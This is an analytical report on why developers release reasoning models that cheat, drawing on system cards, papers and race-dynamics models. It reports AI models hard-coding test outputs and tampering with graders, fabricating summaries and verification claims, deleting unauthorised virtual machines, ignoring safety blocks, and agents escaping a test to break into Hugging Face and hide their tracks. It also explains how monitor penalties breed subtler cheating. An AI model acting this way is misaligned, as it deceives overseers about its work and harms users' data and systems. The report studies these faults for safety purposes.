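# Release schedules, compute costs and benchmark competition as pressures against extra alignment training

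## Over-optimization and the option of another training stage

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sell such models, largely for programming and research. Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a report on its tests, safeguards and known faults. Since early 2025, developers have released several models after finding that they sometimes cheat on tasks, overstate what they have finished or go beyond their instructions, and have disclosed these faults in the system cards.

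In principle, the developers could have trained the models further before releasing them. Four pressures might explain why they did not: the cost of computing, the release schedule, competition on benchmarks (the public tests on which developers compare models), and the loss of capability that safety training can cause. A less suspicious explanation may be that nobody knew a reliable fix, or that the developers judged the faults tolerable. To weigh these explanations, it helps to know where the faults come from and what another training stage would involve.

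### How a reasoning model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word across trillions of words of text. This produces a base model that contains a great deal of knowledge but follows requests poorly. Everything after that is post-training, which the practical handbook *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

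In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. This stage can be small. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek prepared its R1 model with only thousands of long reasoning examples, which were enough to teach the format and keep later training stable. In preference tuning, the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, often through a learned grader, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards those that scored well. For mathematics and code, the grader is typically an ordinary program that runs tests or compares the final answer with a known one.

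DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, makes the mechanism easy to see. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives the weight

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

where *m* is the mean reward of the group and *s* its standard deviation. A positive weight makes that attempt's text more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Only the reward enters the formula. How the attempt earned it does not.

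### How a model learns to print the expected outputs

In an invented example, a model is asked to write a program that reads a whole number and prints its largest prime factor. The grader runs the program on 15, 28 and 97, and awards one point if it prints 5, 7 and 97, and zero otherwise. The model makes eight attempts. Five contain mistakes and score zero. One factors numbers correctly. The other two do no arithmetic and use a lookup table that gives 5 for 15, 7 for 28 and 97 for 97.

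The mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing attempt gets a weight of about +1.3 and each failing one about −0.8. The honest program and the two lookups all pass, so they get the same weight. Repeated over thousands of tasks, this training raises the measured reward, even though the lookup prints nothing when given 30 as input.

Reward hacking means satisfying a check or grader without doing the intended task. It is the most visible result of over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the measured reward after it has stopped improving what the reward was meant to measure. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

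The arithmetic also suggests that harder tasks should make the problem worse, since a lookup accounts for a larger share of the passes when honest solutions are rare. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and asks for a rule that separates the eastbound from the westbound ones, such as "it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the trains by name, and a checker that looked only at the resulting labels accepted the list. Together, the models tested used 40 such shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which the model typically cheated after several failed attempts at a general solution.

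A released model no longer receives any reward, so its cheating must be a habit carried over from training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this with four pairs of open models, comparing each reasoning model with the version that preceded its RL training. In every pair, the later version exploited flaws in its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. In one pair, the added training also included preference tuning, so RL may not account for all of that difference.

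### The forms the fault takes

Gaming tests in code is the best-documented form. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), Anthropic distinguished hard-coding, where the program directly outputs the expected values, from special-casing, where the solution is not general enough. One of its cases is an impossible task, which has no honest solution and so shows whether a model cheats or admits failure. The task was to write a function that computes integrals, and Anthropic had planted an error in the fourth test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, failed to get the fourth test to pass, and then inserted the expected values for all four. It reported success and listed the special cases among the features. Some models go further and tamper with the grader. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the independent evaluator METR describes several cases,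 including one where OpenAI's o3 redefined the equality operation so that the scoring code always found a match.

Models also claim to have done work they have not done. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a folder of small tasks in which one task file was empty, plus a checker that tested only whether the answer was in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checker's code and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

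Confident guessing needs no tampering at all. If a grader compares only the final answer, giving up scores zero for certain, while a guess scores one with some small probability. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) offers this as a conjecture about why models search for answers and present them as derivations. No training experiment backs it yet. The behaviour itself is easy to find, however. Asked for the episode titles of a television season, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted in its reasoning that it did not have them and should admit this, then gave a full list with no caveat. (The list happened to be right.)

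Flattery comes from a different kind of grader, the user. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and the new version began to validate users' doubts and encourage their anger. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported that OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal. Because people like agreement, a reward based on their ratings favors it.

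Models also sometimes exceed their authorisation. OpenAI disclosed in the system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though the rates remained low in absolute terms. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI's description of the model as "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals". RL plausibly produces this too, since an agent rewarded only for finished tasks gains nothing by stopping to ask. But the evidence is weaker outside coding. In the four-pair comparison, exploitation rose by an average of 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from cheats that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that RL instils.

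### What a developer can do late

If a developer finds one of these faults shortly before launch, the cost of an alignment stage depends on how far back in the pipeline the correction has to start. An alignment stage here means any training that the developer adds or changes mainly to correct behaviour.

The Allen Institute for AI has published unusually detailed timings for an open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, supervised fine-tuning and its tests took two, and the final RL runs took about five. The team later continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 chips to raise capability. At the same price, that extension comes to about $226,000, so it added roughly 8%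 to the cost and 38% to the training time. Olmo 3 is small by 2026 standards, and a richer developer could use more chips to train faster, but time looks like a tighter constraint than money for an extra stage of this kind.

The times below are rough estimates, with the Olmo 3 figures as a guide where a remedy involves training.

| Remedy | Time | Main cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the graders and repeat the RL run | Weeks | A second RL run and a new round of tests | Whatever the model learned from the faulty graders |
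| Add a corrective fine-tuning or RL stage | Days to weeks | New examples or a new grader, a shorter run, retesting | Behaviour that the new material covers |
| Remove a harmful training component | Weeks or months to find it, then retraining | Investigation | One cause, mostly in later models |
| Patch the system prompt | Hours | Very little | Products where the developer writes the prompt |
| Add monitoring | Days to weeks | Computing for every monitored task | Catches cheating; the model stays as it was |
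| Release with a warning | None | Some embarrassment | Users who read it |

Repairing the graders has the cleanest experimental support. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models on the train puzzles, changing only the checker. One checker looked at the labels. The stricter one also renamed all the trains and applied the model's rule again, which leaves a rule like "it carries a red car" intact but breaks any list of names. The gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept widening under the lax checker, but stayed near zero under the strict one. The experiment covered a single family of puzzles with a known loophole, whereas production graders cover thousands of environments whose loopholes nobody has listed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore proposes attacking the checker with bad solutions before training begins, when repairing it doesn't require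 repeating a run. A developer can also add a learned judge that looks at intent, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that this requires extra memory and computation throughout training.

A corrective stage is quicker because it starts from the finished model. METR warned against the tempting approach of penalising the model whenever a monitor detects cheating. The penalty discourages cheating in general but rewards cheating that the monitor misses, so the measured rate can fall while the model still cheats in subtler ways. METR preferred to use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them in the scoring code, which means returning to the slower remedy. A corrective stage may also reduce the model's reasoning performance, a loss known as a safety tax.

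Sometimes a single component causes the problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trivial fault, the models' growing use of goblins in metaphors, but it gives a rare timeline of a late discovery. OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Only after GPT-5.4 did it find the source, a reward that was meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but also favoured creature words. The habit had spread beyond that personality, and OpenAI found many of these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to that model's prompt instead.

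How well a prompt works varies widely. In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, explicitly telling models not to use a particular exploit made all but one use it less often. The rate fell nearly to zero in a sales task but only slightly in some coding tasks. In practice, a developer would not have a list of exploits to forbid. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task.

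Developers combine these measures. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic made partial corrections in training before launch, then disclosed what remained and advised customers to use system prompts that ask for general solutions and to watch for unexpected edits to test files. After a release, developers can also restore the old model. OpenAI began doing this with GPT-4o three days after the update, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that the rollback itself took 24 hours. A rollback requires an acceptable older version, and users lose any other improvements from the update.

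### Judging whether a later version fixed the fault

Because developers rarely explain why they left out a training stage, much of the evidence has to come from what happened to the same fault in the next model. The strength of that evidence depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Was the fault known at release?
2. Did the developer repeat a comparable test on the later model?
3. Did the rate fall?
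4. Did the developer name the change responsible?

A known fault is one that the developer measured or observed before release, according to its own documents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing was a known fault because Anthropic, after missing it in user testing, found it in training transcripts before launch using automated classifiers. The goblins were unknown when GPT-5.1 came out but known by GPT-5.5, because employees noticed them in testing. GPT-4o's flattery is a borderline case, since expert testers had raised concerns but OpenAI went ahead with the release. A fault that surfaces only after release is not evidence that the developer chose to leave it in. At most it shows that the developer tested too briefly or for the wrong things. Deployment simulation is one of the better methods developers now have for finding faults before release. The developer reruns past real conversations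 or coding sessions with the new model to predict how often it will misbehave.

METR found that o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on one of its task suites as on another, so comparing rates from different tests is almost useless for identifying a trend. Published rates can also change. Anthropic later corrected one cheating rate for Claude Opus 4, measured with a prompt that discouraged cheating, from 5% to 19%.

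A higher rate on the same test is a regression, while a lower rate counts as a documented fix. The case for a fix is stronger when the developer names the cause, because the rate may also fall if a more capable model solves honestly what its predecessor could not, or cheats in ways the classifier misses. Anthropic reported lower rates for the Claude 4 models than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and named several changes, including closer monitoring during training, environments with fewer loopholes and a more robust reward signal. It made these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed.

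Even four clear answers establish only that a remedy existed by the later release, but the charge against a developer is that it had one at the earlier release and did not use it. The Claude 4 models came three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic had already promised further work on the fault in the 3.7 Sonnet card. It may have had the remedy partly developed when it released 3.7 Sonnet, or it may have found it in the weeks that followed.

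## What each explanation for releasing a flawed model predicts

If Anthropic already had a half-finished remedy when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some pressure made it unwilling to wait. No such pressure is needed to explain the release if Anthropic found the remedy only afterwards. Six explanations for releases of this kind have been proposed, several by people inside the companies. More than one can be true of the same release, so the most useful predictions are those that only one explanation makes.

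### What a fix would cost

The simplest explanation is that extra alignment training takes too much compute away from other work. A developer could use the same chips to train a stronger model or serve paying customers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models competing AI companies under this constraint, but his numbers give little support to the idea that compute is the deciding factor. In his illustrative scenario, the companies put half of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety. Moving one percentage point out of capability research delays 18 months of progress by 0.11 months, or about three days. In the model, the companies stay at full speed because they are competing for commercial leadership. Under a common limit on research, the same progress would take 69 months. Because Gan set the strength of the competition to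 make the companies race at the assumed speed, this result illustrates the argument but isn't a measurement of real competition.

The explanation that insiders give most openly is the pressure not to delay. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote of "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, added that commercial incentives can spur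 a race to the bottom and that companies need adequate time to align their models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that there is a race and attributes it to market share and investors' cash, but notes that Amodei's own company is winning it. These sources all discuss the pace of AI as a whole, so it is an inference that the same pressure stops a company from spending three more weeks on one model's habit of gaming tests.

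Benchmarks may discourage developers from repairing a flaw if the repair earns no points or loses some. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that models keep making things up because most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Graders that check only the answer create the same incentive in training. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with a probability *q* of being right would be worth 2*q* − 1 points on average, so guessing would raise the expected score only when *q* was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues want to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored, since adding more tests for made-up answers would leave the incentive unchanged. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of leaderboards and learned graders. The argument also applies to coding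 tests that accept a lookup table, where a model trained to admit failure would score lower without being any less able.

Another possible explanation is that extra alignment training would make the model less capable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a contest between rival economies, each of which values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If alignment slows the growth of capability, each economy does best by cutting alignment to the lowest workable level, whatever the other does. This result depends on the economies giving no weight to harm or customers. Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes instead that more safety training need not make a model less useful, since a developer can mix in material that preserves its other skills. Only experiments can settle which assumption holds for a given fault.

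### No fix, or no need for one

The remaining explanations don't require competitive pressure. One is that developers don't know how to remove the fault reliably. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as often contextual, harder to measure than skills such as solving mathematics problems, and so harder to optimize. That fits the difficulty with penalizing detected cheating, which can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

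The other explanation is that the developer considers the flaw tolerable and expects real use to show how to repair it. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It argues that AI advances through a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, and that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI was already making this case at the time of GPT-3, when it found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

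OpenAI's best example comes from *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, trained it to remember them better, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. This is good evidence that using a model uncovers faults. But the use was internal and limited, so the case also suggests that a developer can learn a good deal before selling a model to the public. It gives little support for releasing a model with a fault that the developer has already found.

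### Why a race lowers safety

Much of the theory behind the delay explanation goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

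Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By lowering its safety by a small amount *ε*, a team raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

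or total safety if that comes out above 1. Extra teams lower the safety level because a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by making its own AI more dangerous.

When every capability is public, the leader needs to watch only the runner-up. A runner-up that trails by *Δ* can overtake only by choosing a safety level *Δ* below the leader's, and once the leader's safety is down to *Δ*/*e*, this no longer pays. The leader settles there, so a narrow lead produces a dangerous AI. In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability *x* and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which means that the weakest teams take the largest risks. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

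| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. When *μ* and the enmity are both low, public information can be safer than private information.

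Several of these assumptions don't fit today's developers. They sell one model after another and earn money from each, so there is no single finish line. A model that games tests leads to complaints rather than a disaster that ends the race, and customers who dislike the fault can switch to a rival. The teams in the race model also choose only once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, they can't observe and respond to each other.

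Later models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams earn money in every round in proportion to their speed, but an unsafe team may be found out and sell nothing. If skipping precautions makes a team *s* times as fast and the chance of discovery is *p*, skipping raises its income only when (1 − *p*)*s* is above 1. A team that would gain 50% in speed should therefore take precautions once *p* passes one third. But a developer that describes a fault in its system card has in effect reported itself and still sells the model, so the real penalty must be much smaller than the loss of all sales.

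In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's capability exceeds that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if the risk is low, can hold back without government enforcement if it is high, and may do either if it is in between. Most of the faults in system cards, such as gaming a coding test, would not come close to ending a company's profits, so the theory also predicts racing for them. However, it reverses the 2013 result on information. If companies can hide new capabilities until deployment, restraint becomes harder, because one company can build a larger lead before the other can respond.

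People behave somewhat as these theories suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory game in which participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily. If companies behave like these participants, the developers that skip alignment stages should mostly be the ones trying to catch up.

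### When to stop a training run

A race between developers may explain why a developer doesn't add a stage of alignment training. It doesn't explain as well why the developer continues the RL run that causes the flaw for so long, since stopping early would save both time and compute.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where such a run should stop. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" grader stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy graders. They then trained language models to please a proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. For RL, the gold score followed

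*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it started with. The constant *α* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Larger proxy graders had a smaller *β*.

The curve's slope is zero at its peak, where *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain is gone. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, quality peaks at about 1.8 when *d* is 4.5. A developer that continues to *d* = 8 loses a quarter of the peak gain, and at 12.2 the model is no better than it was at the start.

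A common safeguard penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments it had the same effect as early stopping, and the gold score depended only on the distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Replacing the grader during training, with fresh judgments each time, looks more promising. Gao and colleagues calculate that *k* rounds add *βd* log *k* to the final score. In the example, four rounds would raise the score at *d* = 8 from 1.35 to about 5.8. The size of that gain depends heavily on the assumptions that *α* and *β* stay constant from round to round and that the distances add up.

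The curve has held up fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate grader, although another simple curve fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that it remains less clear how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

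A developer's main difficulty in deciding when to stop training is that it can see the proxy score but has to estimate the gold one. The peak is also a peak in overall quality, so if honest ability is growing faster than cheating, quality can still be rising while the model cheats more often. A developer that stops early enough to prevent the cheating gives up capability. The law may not apply to the worst cases. Gao and colleagues studied learned graders and models too weak to manipulate them, and cautioned that the curve might not hold for stronger models. OpenAI's o3, which rewrote the equality test in its scoring code, is the kind of model they meant.

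### The release choice as an inequality

The explanations are easier to compare as parts of one calculation. A developer that cares only about its own profit should add the stage if

*p*(*H* + *L*) > *C* + *D* + *K*

where *p* is the chance that the stage works, *H* the harm it would then prevent, as far as the developer pays for it, and *L* the lost custom it would prevent. On the other side are the costs of compute (*C*), delay (*D*) and lost capability (*K*). If nobody knows a reliable fix, *p* is small. If the fault is tolerable, *H* and *L* are small, and a developer that believes in iterative deployment will count the lessons it misses while waiting as part of *D*. Benchmarks can affect both sides, because a lower score looks to buyers like lost capability, and buyers who choose by scores won't notice the repair.

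Tsoy's model shows why *L* may be smaller than it should be. When a provider pays for safety training, companies that build products on its AI model have fewer accidents and can afford higher fees. But the provider and these companies bargain over the fees, so the provider recovers only part of the benefit and may invest too little in safety. Tsoy focuses on everyday failures such as bad advice, so the analysis is a reasonable match for cheating on tasks.

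The figures in this example are invented. A developer finds that its new model games tests in difficult coding tasks. An extra stage of alignment training would take three weeks and have a 70% chance of fixing the fault. It would cost $5 million in computing, $60 million in delayed sales and $15 million in lost capability, or $80 million altogether. The fault would cost the developer $20 million in refunds and support if left alone.

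If customers hardly mind the cheating, it might drive away $40 million of business. The stage is then worth 0.7 × (20 + 40) = $42 million, and the developer releases the model as it is. If they mind enough to take away $150 million of business, the stage is worth 0.7 × (20 + 150) = $119 million, and the developer waits. The developer's decision changes when the lost business reaches about $94 million.

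Free computing would change neither decision. If the stage caused no delay, the developer would add it in both cases. If its chance of working fell to 40%, the developer would release the model without it, even with the angrier customers. Suppose the fault also cost users $80 million that they never recovered from the developer. The stage would then be worth $98 million to everyone combined, even with the tolerant customers, but the developer would still skip it.

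Amodei thinks the rewards for safety are larger than people assume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which recruits, and sometimes customers, choose the more responsible company until its rivals copy it. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He was gloomier in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage quoted by the blogger Lockwood, he acknowledged that steering models has some commercial benefit but expected the race to make work on the risks increasingly hard. Amodei has an obvious interest in people believing the hopeful version. If it is right, we should expect developers to advertise lower cheating rates and rivals to hurry to match them.

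### Telling the explanations apart

The strongest evidence that a developer released a flawed model to avoid a delay would be that it left out a fix it already knew, even though the fix needed little compute and didn't weaken the model. Little besides the release schedule could explain that choice, unless the developer thought the flaw too minor to fix.

Comparing rivals tests the competition explanation more broadly. Two developers that launch within weeks of each other, sell to the same customers and report the same benchmarks are under roughly equal pressure. If one model cheats far more often than the other, competition can't fully explain the difference, which must come partly from the developers' graders, skill or tolerance for cheating.

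| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute is too costly | Developers skip expensive stages but keep cheap ones, and skip fewer when they have chips to spare | Developers skip repairs that need very little computing |
| Delay loses the market | Developers skip even cheap, known repairs when a launch is close, especially if they are behind | Developers postpone launches to repair similar faults |
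| Benchmarks do not reward the fix | Faults that cost points disappear while faults that earn points stay, until the scoring changes | Cheating falls although the scoring stays the same |
| The fix lowers capability | The same model does worse on honestly graded tasks after the stage | The stage removes the fault and ability holds steady |
| No reliable fix is known | Serious attempts fail or push the fault into new forms, even without a deadline | The developer had a working method before the release |
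| The fault is tolerable and use will teach the repair | Developers hold back models with severe faults but release those with mild ones, and later repairs draw on incidents from real use | Developers release models with severe faults, or learn nothing from use that they did not already know |

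## OpenAI's system cards, from o3 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's releases are useful for testing these predictions because the company sells each new model to much the same customers as the last one, and its recent system cards include results for the old and new models on the same tests.

### From o3 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and METR soon found it cheating heavily on some tasks. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, then studied a related fault called covert action. OpenAI defined this as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers gave o3 an extra stage of training against it, then ran 26 tests that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. A few serious cases remained, including some where the model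 reasoned about the rules it had learned and broke them anyway.

In 2025 OpenAI already had an alignment stage that worked against one fault, concealment, at least in staged tests. The stage came too late for o3's release, and a model can do a lot of damage without hiding anything.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to its system card, OpenAI tried to reduce deception by training the model on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish them, which reverses the usual incentive to bluff. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, a monitor flagged deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, compared with 4.8% of o3's.

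Three months later, GPT-5.1 Thinking showed a new form of dishonesty called "calculator hacking", in which it used its web browser to do arithmetic and then behaved as if it had looked something up. OpenAI attributed this to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in a simulated release of the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. A bug like this is about the easiest fault to fix, since the developer mainly has to stop rewarding the behaviour.

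The GPT-5.6 card gives no figure for GPT-5.5's goblins, so it doesn't show whether removing the reward behind them worked. The card also reports that OpenAI replaced a different prompt patch with training. Earlier models had relied on extra-cautious instructions to stop them overwriting users' files, and OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without the instructions. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it at finishing a difficult task without overwriting files.

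### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI made Sol generally available on 9 July 2026, along with two smaller models. To forecast Sol's behaviour in chat, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT users who allow this use of their data. It removed the last reply in each conversation, had Sol write a new one, and used an automatic grader to label any faults. It did the same with GPT-5.5, so that flaws in the procedure would affect both models alike.

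OpenAI used this method to predict that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. When OpenAI compared its simulation of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's real conversations, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is larger than a 30% fall (a factor of about 1.4). Comparing one simulation with another should cancel some of that error. But OpenAI also checked many categories at a lenient threshold, with a 10% chance of a false alarm in each, and didn't correct for the number of checks. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

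Coding sessions are harder to replay because an agent changes files and calls other programs as it works. OpenAI restored each codebase to its state at the time and used a second model to simulate the tools' responses, based on records of real ones. A judge model then saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to identify the real one in each. It chose the simulated session 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

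A monitor used the model's written reasoning to grade each new turn for severity from 0 to 4. Most misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence or success, gets a low grade. Severity 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 requires the action to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen that grade only in artificial tests of the monitor and in false alarms.

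### GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026

Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the coding simulation, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of Sol. OpenAI also saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results.

In one case, a user gave Sol permission to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. In another case, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although its script had just assigned the known answer.

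A long coding task can present one obstacle after another, which gives a model more chances to exceed its instructions than a chat reply does. This may be why Sol could improve in chat but get worse in coding. OpenAI suspected that Sol's greater persistence was partly to blame, especially at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. System prompts that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. Customers also pay for persistence, so this diagnosis gives some support to the idea that fixing the problem would reduce capability.

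OpenAI defended the release by saying that the absolute rates were low. It advised users to supervise the agent, particularly in long sessions, and described the fault as a major focus of research for future models. It also pointed out how much Sol had sped up its own development work, but did not explain why it hadn't trained the fault away before the release.

Figures that OpenAI published two months later show what "low" meant. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, each simulated for a single turn, Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above, about one per 740 tasks. A programmer who gave it 30 such tasks a day would see a severe flag roughly every five working weeks if outside work resembled OpenAI's, which the company warns it may not. Flags at severity 1 or 2 came up on 19.46% of the tasks, so the argument from low rates works for deleted data but not for milder faults.

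Whether Sol cheated more than its predecessor also depended on the test. METR found so much cheating that it could not trust its measurement of Sol's ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's runs on hacking tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. But on one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

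The card also shows that OpenAI could make late corrections when it wanted to. Four private testing firms began attacking Sol's safeguards on 3 June, looking for prompts that would make it help with hacking or biological weapons. Before launch, OpenAI fixed everything they found. Many of the repairs were to the filters around the model, which are quicker to change than the model itself, so the comparison with retraining is loose. Still, OpenAI treated dangerous misuse as something to fix before release but left overreach for the next model, which fits the explanation that it judged the overreach tolerable.

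### The Hugging Face incident

That judgement soon looked worse. In July, according to Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly secure test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and tried to cover their tracks. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and the incident centred on its hardest problems. Like a model that tampers with its grader, they took a shortcut, but theirs involved breaking into another company's servers.

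OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argues, based on tests run after the attack, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The company still paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training in response. OpenAI did not describe how much that work achieved. But if it could strengthen the training so quickly, a complete lack of known remedies probably wasn't why it hadn't done so before.

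### GPT-6 Astra against Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on a new set of alignment tests. One test begins just after a second model has blocked a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. Another begins just after the agent has met a warning such as an "access denied" error. A third gives the agent an extremely hard hacking task and puts an easier, forbidden target beside it. A workplace test gives the agent ambiguous instructions for using email, sales and project software, but there is always a safe way to finish.

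| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Coding simulation, flags at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Coding simulation, flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Ignored a warning | 64% | 19% |
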